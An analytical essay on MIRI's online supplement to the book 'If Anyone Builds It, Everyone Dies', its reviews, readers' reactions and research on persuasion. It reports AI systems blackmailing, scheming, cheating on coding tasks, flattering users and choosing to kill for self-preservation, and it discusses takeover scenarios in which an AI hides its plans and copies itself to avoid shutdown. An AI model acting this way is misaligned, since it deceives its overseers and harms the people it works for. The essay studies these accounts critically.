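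MIRI's *What if AI is developed only slowly* answers the question without a parable about dragons. "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways," MIRI writes. AI might become dangerous within six months, or the field might wait six years for an insight that takes another six to mature. Either way, in MIRI's view, AIs keep improving, people can't improve themselves fast enough to keep up, and machines gain more and more power. Eventually a group of AIs will be able to take the planet's resources. After that, things go well only if something in the group cares deeply about "happy, healthy, free people".

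This reply is more useful than the dragon parable because a critic can see where to disagree with it. It is a reasonable answer to someone who expects slow AI to stay weak. But Collier and Barnett expect people to spend the extra years learning how to build AIs that do care, and MIRI's reply doesn't mention that learning.

MIRI's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* comes closer to addressing their objection. The argument for racing is that if the smartest AIs always need most of the world's computers, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of them, so change will be gradual and people will have time to adapt. MIRI replies that growing more AIs sooner won't teach anyone how to make them care about anything in particular. It also cites Soares's argument that alignment takes *serial effort*, meaning work whose steps must be done in order, so extra people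 can't do it all at once.

If Soares is right about serial effort, researchers need time most, and slow progress would give them more of it. MIRI could consistently say that an extra twelve years would help but not be enough. It would then have to explain why twelve years would fall short, which Collier says the authors never defended.

The long answer to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* gives more reasons to expect a sudden change. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times larger. They grew gradually, yet the gap in ability became enormous. MIRI suggests that an AI model three or four times larger than today's might cross a similar threshold, but adds, "Or maybe not!"

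A note on the same page makes this harder to use as a warning. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4, four years later, had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is roughly five fourfold increases, and none produced an AI that could take over the world. MIRI admits that nobody knows where such a threshold is or how close AI has come to it. This uncertainty is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that slower progress would leave people no safer.

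### Six incidents

Critics who wanted more evidence from real systems can find some online. Barnett and colleagues, who are unimpressed by it, quote a list of six cases that MIRI offers as signs that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness":

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
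- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

MIRI says that its theory of alien drives predicts exactly these cases, "in sharp contrast" with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. The list is fairly strong evidence against the second theory, since the companies plainly did not want most of this behavior and it happened anyway. The list doesn't show how often such behavior happens, because MIRI picked the cases for their fit and didn't compare them with the ordinary conversations in which nothing went wrong.

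The supplement's examples are weaker evidence that the drives are alien. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is "distinctly human", since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They think a theory of human drives fits the cases better. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that this hardly matters, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also bring disaster. That may be true, but relying on this answer means abandoning the book's explanation of the danger, which depends on the AI wanting something much stranger than power or praise.

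The book loses something by leaving the list out of chapter 4, which is devoted to aliens and Mink. Transformer's reviewer complained that the book did not draw nearly enough on the growing evidence that its concerns were starting to come true, and the list's six short items would have taken less than a page. They would have dated quickly in print, though, as examples of AI behavior do.

A website should be a good place for examples that go out of date, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows what a fuller version looks like. METR had collected 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and found both in 25 of them. Neither METR's catalogue nor MIRI's list can give a rate of misbehavior. But METR has a rule for what belongs in its catalogue,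 so an outsider can check whether a case qualifies. A chatbot that flatters its users probably wouldn't qualify, since flattery isn't clearly against what they intended. MIRI chose its six cases to support a theory, and a critic has no comparable way to check the choice.

### A treaty with footnotes

The longest document on the site, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is for policymakers. MIRI wrote it because people, including members of both houses of Congress, kept asking what legislation would help. MIRI warns that its staff aren't policy experts and have "possibly made some foolish mistakes". It doesn't expect governments to adopt such a treaty until they are more aware of the danger.

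Under Article I, each member state would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. An International Superintelligence Agency would check that states kept the promise. Its council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The agency's head could change a technical limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

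After each article, MIRI explains its choices and cites precedents. The voting rules, for example, come from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not in the United Nations. MIRI points out that it already accepts nuclear inspections without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty requires monitoring of any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. One H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running constantly would do about 5 × 10²³ in a year and take twenty years to finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations. MIRI chose a limit that hardly any private person would exceed but that would still make it difficult to split a big training run among many small groups of chips.

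Transformer's reviewer complained that the book didn't explain why governments should adopt these particular measures. The treaty's notes do give reasons for the chip limit, and this is the supplement's clearest success in answering a reviewer. But the book sets the limit at eight chips, which it calls clearly safe, and MIRI acknowledges in a footnote that the treaty allows twice as many. MIRI describes the treaty's numbers as guesses that need more study.

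The treaty also defines superintelligence differently from the book, as AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is sensible drafting, because a ban needs a definition tied to the harm. But it means that a superintelligence can kill everyone by definition, whereas the book has to argue for that in chapter 6.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, the speaker says that an ideal treaty would prevent the danger, let countries check on one another and cost little, and admits that the draft doesn't fully achieve this. MIRI's governance team published a new version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) leaves most of the checking to leading states such as the United States and China instead of a central agency.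 It opens with the book's thesis, then considers how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, so an official who thinks the book is far too confident can still consider the proposal.

The new version is more than fifty pages long, and MIRI published a short summary of it in May 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) refers readers with questions to the full report, much as the book refers them to the website.

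### Judging the book without the website

Dividing the material this way saves most readers a lot of reading. They can skip the question about horses if it never occurred to them, or find an answer in a minute or two if it did. The division is worse for readers whose doubts concern the main argument. MIRI writes in its *Resources for Introduction* that the book was meant "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument", and that nobody needs to read the website from end to end.

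By that standard, it is fair to judge the book by its printed text. Leaving out the horses matters little, because they answer a side question. But whether people can learn enough from weaker AIs to align a stronger one is part of the core argument, so even a good answer online would not have excused leaving it out of the book.

The website sometimes refers a doubtful reader back to the book. The comparison between evolution and gradient descent is among the book's most disputed parts, but MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 4* skips the question of how the two differ, and what that implies for an AI's wants, on the grounds that the chapter covers it "implicitly". A reader who found the printed comparison too loose is unlikely to be satisfied with that.

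The extra material also didn't settle the matter for reviewers who knew about it. Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, mentions the "extensive online resources" and still finds the central thesis unproven. He thinks it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last is again the question about slow progress. Huntington liked the book and noticed the QR codes, but he quotes only from the printed pages.

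MIRI could improve a weak online answer at any time, unlike a printed one. It is hard to tell whether it has, because the answers on horses, slow development and takeoff are undated. MIRI's *But won't we run out of data* puts ChatGPT's revenue at $3.7 billion for 2024 and gives only a projection for 2025, which suggests that nobody has updated that answer in 2026. The missing dates are also a problem for critics, because MIRI could reword a passage they had quoted and later readers would not know.

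The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also backs short texts with very long ones. The main statements in its summaries for policymakers end with the numbers of the supporting sections in the full report, so a skeptical official can go straight from a sentence to its evidence. The book's QR codes lead to material for a whole chapter, so a reader who doubts a sentence has to work out which answer, if any, supports it.

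## Did reviewers and lay readers find the book clear or evasive?

A book is *readable* if its sentences and stories make people want to keep reading. It is *clear* if readers who finish it can say what the authors claim and which premises the claim depends on. It is *responsive* if the authors answer the objections a thoughtful reader is likely to raise. A book can have some of these qualities and lack others.

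"Evasive" is a more serious charge. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* comes close to calling the book that. It accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of offering thought experiments and "unexamined premises" for a claim that needs extraordinary evidence. But a short book has to leave out nearly everything. An omission is evasive only if it leaves out a premise the argument needs or an objection that would defeat the argument if it were right. Authors can be evasive in this sense without meaning to be.

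### Sixteen reviews

Nine of the reviews in the table below come from newspapers and magazines for general readers: the Guardian, the Times, the Observer, New Scientist, the Times Literary Supplement (TLS), the New York Times, the Atlantic, the Washington Post and the New Statesman. Watkins (2025) wrote the New Statesman review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*. Publishers Weekly and Kirkus review new books for the trade. Kraus wrote for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, and Kelsey Piper wrote for The Argument.

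Those thirteen had all appeared by early December 2025, and the other three are from 2026. Linß wrote *Maschine gegen Mensch* (2026) for the German news agency KNA, and Jeremy Williams (2026) reviewed the book for the British blog The Earthbound Report and Huntington for *Family Medicine*. The selection favors prominent outlets and some variety, so it is not a random sample. All but one of the reviews are in English. A dash means the reviewer's verdict isn't clear enough to sort.

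| Review | The writing | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Clear | Accepts it |
| Times | Readable, at times like a thriller | Finds it credible |
| Observer | "A lot of fun" | Unconvinced |
| New Scientist | "Extremely readable" | "Fatally flawed" |
| TLS | Entertaining | "Deeply flawed" |
| New York Times | Like a Scientology manual | – |
| Atlantic | Rambling and condescending | Wrong |
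| Washington Post | Sounds aggrieved | – |
| New Statesman | Best in the Sable chapters | – |
| Publishers Weekly | Some parables work better than others | Worth taking seriously, but one-sided |
| Kirkus | – | Accepts it |
| Lawfare | Persuasive | Unproven |
| The Argument | Maddening | Agrees with about half |
| KNA | Easy to follow | Plausible |
| The Earthbound Report | Brisk and entertaining | Logic fails |
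| Family Medicine | Nontechnical, "not shrill" | Accepts it |

Nine of these reviewers liked the writing, and four of those nine accepted the argument. Ian Leslie of the Observer praised the authors' "clarity, verve, and barely suppressed glee", but doubted that superintelligence is imminent or that it would probably end humanity.

Only two reviewers disliked the writing and also gave a clear verdict on the argument. Adam Becker rejected it in the Atlantic, and Piper accepted about half. Two reviews are too few to show that reviewers who disliked the prose were less likely to accept the argument fully. If two of these eleven reviews were picked at random, there would be a 38% chance (21 of 55 possible pairs) that neither was among the four that accept the argument. Transformer's reviewer, who isn't in the table, accepted much of the case but still found the book a chore.

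The Sable story divided people most. Watkins says the book is "not a serious book" but thinks the three chapters about Sable are its best. The Spectator's reviewer calls the book partly "third-rate sci-fi". The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, finds the story "simultaneously baroque and thin".

Kraus objects more specifically that Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without question, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. He considers this unrealistic now and even less likely in a world with AI as able as Sable. But Linß, writing in September 2026, found it oppressive how much of the story connects with reality. The news had changed since Kraus's review, and hers opens with reports of AI agents doing things that nobody had trained them to do.

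### Specialists and newcomers

Marcus (who reviewed the book for the TLS), Becker, Kraus and Piper had all worked or written on AI before, and none of them fully accepted the argument. Five of the eight other reviewers with a clear verdict did. If the five acceptances were distributed at random among these twelve reviewers, there would be about a 7% chance that none came from the four specialists. That suggests a real difference, but it could easily disappear if different reviewers were counted as specialists. Mowshowitz, for example, writes mainly about AI and agrees with nearly all of the book.

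The specialists also have different complaints, and they tend to point to a missing premise. Kraus, for example, asks why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to take over. Marcus takes a middle position in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, where he advises, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

Generalists more often ask why an AI would want so much. Williams suggests that endless consumption is a habit of American capitalism that a superintelligence might not share. Konstantinou writes that his desire to cross the street doesn't compel him to conquer the city, even if that would make crossing slightly easier. He suspects that the authors modelled their AI on a Silicon Valley billionaire. Generalists also dislike the tone. Williams objects to the authors' "cocksure confidence", and Grace Byron wrote in the Washington Post that the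 book seemed like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

Watkins and Konstantinou suspect that the authors are hiding how unusual their wider views are. Watkins thinks the plan was to "sane-wash" Yudkowsky for people who buy books at airports, and says that this time he doesn't talk about nuclear strikes on data centers. Konstantinou says the authors downplay their hope that humans will one day re-engineer themselves and build a safe superintelligence.

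Neither omission would be evasive in the sense relevant here, because the prediction of extinction doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for afterward. They also hide less than this suggests. They propose that nuclear powers threaten military strikes on countries doing forbidden AI research, which the Spectator's reviewer attacks. Huntington quotes a passage in which they imagine a mechanical mind that could feel joy and wonder if people made it carefully enough.

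### One reader, before and after

Most reviewers don't say what they believed before reading the book. The LessWrong user dvd does, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. The reviewer has a background in academic social science and national security and hadn't thought much about AI risk, but had read blogs connected with LessWrong for years.

Before reading the book, dvd thought that AI posed serious economic, political and military risks, but extinction seemed far-fetched, something for a few experts to study, like asteroid strikes. The reviewer also suspected that talk of extinction served AI executives by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from present harms, and thought companies devoted to profit were unlikely to kill everyone because doing so isn't profitable.

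After reading the book, dvd was "really just not sure". It had moved dvd toward worrying about extinction but "definitely did not convince me". Part of the change came from the authors' evident sincerity, since their proposal would cost technology companies a great deal of money. Marcus had warned that the authors were probably helping those companies by accidentally hyping their products, but the book had close to the opposite effect on dvd.

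The other influence was the argument that nobody knows where the threshold for superintelligence lies. It is a reply to dvd's point about profit, because a company with no wish to kill anyone could still cross the threshold by accident while trying to get rich.

A commenter asked whether dvd now saw at least a 5 to 10% chance that superintelligence, if built in the next twenty years, would kill literally everyone. dvd wouldn't put a number on that, but accepted at least a 10% chance of something very bad, such as more than half of humanity dying or suffering severely. dvd would also instantly press a pause button if it had no side effects. A table like the one above would list dvd as unconvinced, although the authors had largely succeeded on the practical question of whether to pause.

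### Where the analogies stop

dvd found the prose "genuinely pleasant to read" and could restate the argument in five steps, but thought the authors had chosen easy reading over precision. "The analogies are fun," dvd writes, "but it's never completely clear how literally you're meant to take them."

dvd's example is sucralose, the sweetener the book uses to show how a drive can miss its target. If evolution has a goal, dvd points out, it is reproduction, and in a rich country too much sugar harms health and fertility. Sucralose then helps steer people back toward that goal, and nobody starves because they can't stop eating it. dvd knows that this isn't the intended lesson, and says that the trouble with analogies is "they don't tell me where to stop".

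Konstantinou makes a similar point about birth control and Splenda, a brand of sucralose. The example works if it is meant to show only that an outsider couldn't have predicted people's tastes. It doesn't support the further claim that a strange taste will consume everything else, and even suggests the opposite.

Dvd also found gaps beyond the analogies. Part I persuaded dvd that an AI's desires would be strange and unpredictable, but Part II seemed to assume one very predictable desire, to survive, and dvd "couldn't find an argument about the issue at all". Dvd asked why an AI that is indifferent to people wouldn't also be indifferent to itself, and why Sable cares about its weights rather than about any one running copy. Few people would agree to let a clone replace them, and most don't mind if their own desires drift over time.

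The standard answer is that being shut down or retrained gets in the way of an AI's other goals. The AI needn't value survival for its own sake, and a copy that wants the same thing can carry on the work. One commenter sent dvd to a ten-minute video on the subject. Sable reasons this way on its first night, so the authors were unclear rather than evasive. They gave the reason within the story, where a careful reader mistook it for an extra desire.

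In a passage that the reviewer dvd quotes, the book addresses the complaint about the AI's appetite by considering why an AI wouldn't stop after colonizing Mars. It argues that a mind with many preferences will probably have at least one that a little more matter or energy would satisfy slightly better, much as a millionaire would still accept a billion dollars. The reviewer agrees about the millionaire but replies that people's goals also conflict. For example, dvd would happily kill the mosquitoes in the back yard, and knows how, but doesn't spray because the pesticide would also kill the butterflies and fireflies.

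This is a good objection to the authors' certainty, but it gives less reason to expect survival, because the mosquitoes survive only because they happen to share a yard with insects that dvd likes. A superintelligence's conflicting goals would protect people only if killing them interfered with something else it wanted. The reviewer also concedes that a superintelligence might be able to invent a spray that kills only mosquitoes.

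The last gap is the most serious. The reviewer calls the book's before-and-after division the "load-bearing assumption" and asks why there should be nothing between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one certain to succeed. In war, even sides with a vast advantage sometimes lose through bad luck. An AI that only might win would have roughly human intelligence, and humans often strike too early. If it feared retraining, it would have a reason to hurry. A failed attack would be dreadful, but it would give people clear evidence and perhaps the political will to stop.

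Specialists such as Collier and Kraus question the same division. The reviewer had read a few other reviews, so the agreement isn't fully independent, but it shows that readers don't need technical training to notice the gap.

A defender of the book replied in the comments that the AI would probably know it was better to wait, and that even if people won an early war, they would later face an AI able to outmaneuver all of them. But the defender also called it a "legit critique" that Yudkowsky's way of thinking offers little on the details of the transition. It is fair to call this omission evasive, because the book's near certainty depends on the before-and-after picture, which Yudkowsky and Soares repeat more than they defend.

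Piper searched the online notes for steps missing from the book and says in a footnote that they were usually there, though hardly anyone will check. The reviewer, however, found nothing convincing on these points in either the book or the supplement.

The reviewer dvd found the book thin on international cooperation, the subject dvd knows best. The book repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons but never mentions the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put atomic energy under United Nations control. The plan failed, even though dvd considers the conditions then much more favorable than today's. Leaving it out doesn't affect the book's prediction, but it weakens the case for its remedy, because the plan is the closest precedent.

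The reviewer had also hoped to learn how AI works and was surprised to find "almost no factual information" about it. The reviewer thought the book was at its best on facts, such as the strange token SolidGoldMagikarp, and found the birds and their stones distracting. Another disappointed reader, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had expected a detailed account of how modern systems work and why they might be dangerous. Mowshowitz calls the book the best long explanation of its thesis for new audiences, but dvd couldn't think of anyone to recommend it to and guessed that it might suit insiders.

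### A reader in Spain

A couple of months later, a reader from rural northwestern Spain followed dvd's example with *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*. This reader was also "not persuaded" but more inclined to take the danger seriously, and would recommend the book. The reviewer thought the authors had made their reasoning much easier to follow, and could see how the conclusion followed from the premises, but had doubts about the premises.

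The reviewer also questions the authors' authority. Yudkowsky and Soares don't train or test today's leading models, and the reviewer thinks they treat experts inconsistently, citing famous ones who are worried and elsewhere dismissing the whole field as alchemists. Someone can trust an expert's alarm and distrust the same expert's plan, but a reader who can't check either needs the authors to explain why they accept one and not the other. A commenter who had worked on machine learning in industry replied that working on today's models teaches people how to train better ones and very little about controlling a superintelligence.

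The reviewer was also suspicious that the danger had so many unlucky features. A danger that nobody can test for safely, see coming or undo seemed to the reviewer more like theology than science. Because informed people disagree so much, the reviewer leaned toward a risk of about one in five, which would still be "absurdly high" and call for strong countermeasures.

Both readers found the book easy to read and became more worried, but rejected its certainty. They had followed the forum's debates from a distance and posted long reviews there, so they were probably more patient than most of the book's readers.

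### The technical writers' book club

*AI Book Club recording of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026) includes the transcript of an online discussion of the book by a group of technical writers on March 15, 2026. Johnson, the host, had found the book easy and fun to read in January but was "no more concerned about superintelligent AI" than before. Johnson and another member, Sharon, gave it three stars out of five, and a third member, Dan, gave it three and a half.

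The book club members disagreed about the parables. Sharon, who hadn't finished the book, thought they made the argument less cogent and would have preferred an article in the Atlantic. Molly had read several books for the club that made conflicting predictions, felt that her brain was "like mush", and was glad to have someone tell her a story, but she still didn't know what she thought of the argument. Dan enjoyed the book more once he saw it as a polemic that used old forms such as allegory and fairy tale, though he pointed out that nobody could prove the Sable story false.

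Shari liked the short parables but called the Sable section "just bad science fiction". She remembered an exchange in the alchemists' story in which a sister says the leaders must stop the experiments, and her brother asks whether she really thinks their leaders could agree on anything. She also liked the true story of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded gasoline and the refrigerant Freon, and wondered who his modern equivalent might be. But Sanam enjoyed seeing exactly how Sable would get its robots built and gain access to laboratories. She said the book had convinced her "quite well that things can really go wrong".

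The discussion also showed how much of the argument readers had taken in. Johnson asked why people couldn't just pull the plug, then used the Sable story to answer that an AI might hide its plans and copy itself elsewhere until it was strong enough. He had learned that point from the story, though he still found it far-fetched. Shari remembered Sable as a bad version of the paperclip story, an older thought experiment in which an AI with a single goal turns everything into paperclips. Watkins writes similarly of a being that "just wants to convert matter into infinite paperclips or the like". But Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with "a huge mix of complicated preferences", so some readers had misunderstood them on this point.

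When Sharon described the book to her husband, he first asked whether an AI can really want things, and she put the question to the group. Shari said no, because an AI is "nothing but us" and any bad intentions would come from people. Sanam mentioned experiments in which researchers planted evidence of an affair and a model tried to use it to blackmail a researcher. Johnson repeated the authors' point that a game-playing program doesn't need feelings to pursue a win. Sharon remembered that the authors discuss wanting early in the book, but she still couldn't tell whether other people in the field agreed with them.

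## What do experiments show about stories and warnings as ways to change minds?

The reviewers and book club members all read the version with parables, so they can't know whether the same argument in plain prose would have worried them more or less. An experiment could find out by giving different texts to similar groups of people and comparing the groups afterward. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the book, its excerpts or the video version of the Sable story, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other stories and warnings.

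### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of the book is a survey of people who came to hear Soares talk about it at Harvard on March 11, 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, about half the audience, who filled in the same survey before and after.

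In the survey, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that is only one step up among the seven ranges people could choose from. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

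Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers may have had more to learn, or may have been readier to go along with a confident speaker.

The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of answering the same question twice in one evening. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after such a talk. The audience was unusual too, since 93% agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Listening to Soares and a well-prepared questioner for an hour is also very different from reading the parable about birds and their nests.

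### Getting lost in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story *transportation*. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the story's events. They proposed that it changes beliefs partly by lowering resistance, because disbelieving takes effort and an absorbed reader doesn't want to stop and argue. A vivid story can also feel a little like personal experience, and readers may adopt the views of characters they like.

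Green and Brock measured absorption by asking readers how far they agreed with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." In their first experiment, 97 students read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students who were more absorbed thought such killings were more common.

In the second experiment, 69 students read the same story and then went back to circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four things on average, and the other half between ten and eleven. This fits the idea that absorbed readers argue back less, but the cause could run the other way, because noticing that a story makes no sense can make readers less absorbed in it.

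Green and Brock's fourth experiment, with 258 people, is better evidence that absorption in a story causes readers' beliefs to change. They used instructions to make some readers less absorbed in a story about a boy and a dog stranded on the ice, and those readers' beliefs agreed less with the story.

Green and Brock found that labeling a story as fiction or as fact generally made no difference to its effect on readers. This supports Yudkowsky's 2007 warning about *The Terminator* and suggests that the book's disclaimers do little to weaken the effect of its stories.

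In other ways the book fits the theory poorly. Green and Brock think that stories meet less resistance from readers partly because they imply their conclusions and look like entertainment. The book states its conclusion in its title, and the authors explain each parable soon after telling it. The parables are also short, and few readers will become attached to characters such as the redwood god.

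The Sable story runs for three chapters, which gives readers more time to become absorbed. But one of the scale's 15 statements is "I found myself thinking of ways the narrative could have turned out differently." The LessWrong commenter who thought security staff would have noticed Sable might well agree with that statement and so score as more absorbed, even though the thought was an objection. When a story is part of an argument, a higher score can reflect disagreement rather than absorption.

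### Compared with what?

Many later experiments have tested whether stories persuade, and several meta-analyses have combined the results. These usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.2 is small. It means that a randomly chosen person who got the story would be closer to its view than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

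Stories clearly persuade people more than no message does. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined results from 7,376 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between seeing or reading a story and holding beliefs that agree with it, equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, found a similar effect on beliefs for films, television and radio.

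A writer choosing between a parable and an explanation needs studies that compare stories with plain messages. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a story with a plain message, such as a brochure. Rahmani and colleagues also found 14 comparisons between a story and a plain message with equivalent information. The table gives the story's advantage in each case, and a question mark means the true effect could easily be zero.

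| Comparison | All outcomes | Beliefs only |
|---|---|---|
| Film, TV or radio story against no message or an unrelated one | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Film, TV or radio story against a plain message | 0.23? | 0.01? |
| Story in any medium against a plain message, measured at once | 0.14 | 0.02? |
| The same, measured 1 to 180 days later | 0.16 | 0.11? |

The last column matters most because the book has to change what people believe about superintelligence before it can get them to act. These experiments don't show that stories change beliefs better than plain messages do, and stories may be worse at it than statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. If the same holds for AI, the parables would be better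 at getting convinced readers to act than at convincing doubters.

The evidence on printed stories is contradictory. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found a significant effect for audio and video stories but none for print. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a larger immediate advantage in print than in other media, though the difference could be due to chance. In their data, invented stories had no clear advantage over plain messages. True stories had a small advantage after a delay, but only four studies had used them. This is a weak reason to prefer the book's true anecdotes, such as the one about o1 and the server, to its stories about aliens.

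Most of these experiments were about health or prejudice, and their stories usually depicted the subject directly, as in a film about a woman whose screening test finds a cancer. The Correct-Nest parable is about birds, so the reader has to draw the analogy to AI, and can enjoy the story but reject the analogy. The success of films about cancer is therefore weak evidence about whether a parable about birds will work.

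The effects of stories last for a while. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 immediately and 0.20 when researchers measured it between a week and two years later. The two figures come from different studies, though, and the effect shrank in almost every study that measured it at both times. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over plain messages held up over an average of two months, which suggests that the two kinds of message fade at about the same rate.

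Stories may also keep people reading, which these experiments don't measure because they have participants sit through the whole message, whereas readers can put a book down. In several studies people enjoyed the story more than the plain version, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be attracting an audience. If a parable keeps someone reading who would have abandoned an essay, it can change more minds even if it is no more persuasive per page. The book club was divided on whether the book's parables kept people reading.

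### Frightening people

The largest review of the evidence gives little support to a common objection to the book's title, that terrified people stop listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined five decades of experiments on *fear appeals*, messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat to them. The review covered 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said of fear appeals that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

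Fear appeals worked better when they included steps people could take against the threat. They were also more effective at promoting one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than actions people had to keep repeating.

Advice can reassure people by showing them that they are able to act and that acting will help. The book does fairly well on the first. Near the end, Yudkowsky and Soares ask ordinary readers to contact their representatives and talk about the danger, which almost anyone can do.

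It is much harder for the authors to show that a letter to Congress will help. Unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who gets it even if nobody else gets one, a letter protects its writer only if many other people write, the government acts and rival countries also agree to stop. The authors make this harder by insisting, as in the story of the ladder, that one company stopping alone saves nobody.

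Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more pessimistic about the book's title, arguing that people defend themselves against reminders of death and that most of the public is likely to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The experiments on fear count against a strong version of this claim, but they typically dealt with dangers people already recognised, such as disease. Someone new to the subject may find human extinction too far-fetched to be frightening.

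### Messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something like sign a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, of which jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last.

This method can only rank messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six worked well. People also aren't always right about what would move them to act. The messages were too short to give an argument, so the result applies more to people who see only the book's cover than to people who read it.

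The most popular theme, job loss, might not get MIRI what it wants. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely connected this fear with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even someone who wanted the government to protect jobs could be content with a law that didn't restrict the race to superintelligence.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how reading news about AI affects people's beliefs. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

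The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is a modest change, but the headlines would have taken only a minute or two to read. People still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than a catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from those present harms, as the LessWrong reviewer dvd had suspected before reading the book. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment showed no such drop.

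*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions could still be distracted even if individuals aren't. Legislators have limited time for AI, even if they can worry about two things at once. This part of the concern matters most for the book because MIRI wanted above all to reach policymakers, and a survey of the public can't settle it.

Experiments with longer texts are rarer. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Alexander (2016) asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read either one of four essays about the dangers of AI or an unrelated essay. The last digit of their birth date determined which essay they read. Concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and roughly two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four essays did not differ significantly in their effect, though one was written as questions and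 answers and another was, by its writer's estimate, a fifth as long as the others. Most of these readers already knew the debate, and public knowledge of AI has changed a lot since.

One reader's complaint about the shortest essay also applies to the book. The essay told a parable about an AI that makes paperclips, then assumed that readers would expect the AI to realise how stupid this was. This reader had never expected that, felt patronized and stopped reading. Yudkowsky and Soares run the same risk whenever they have a foolish god voice an objection, because readers may feel insulted whether or not they held it themselves.

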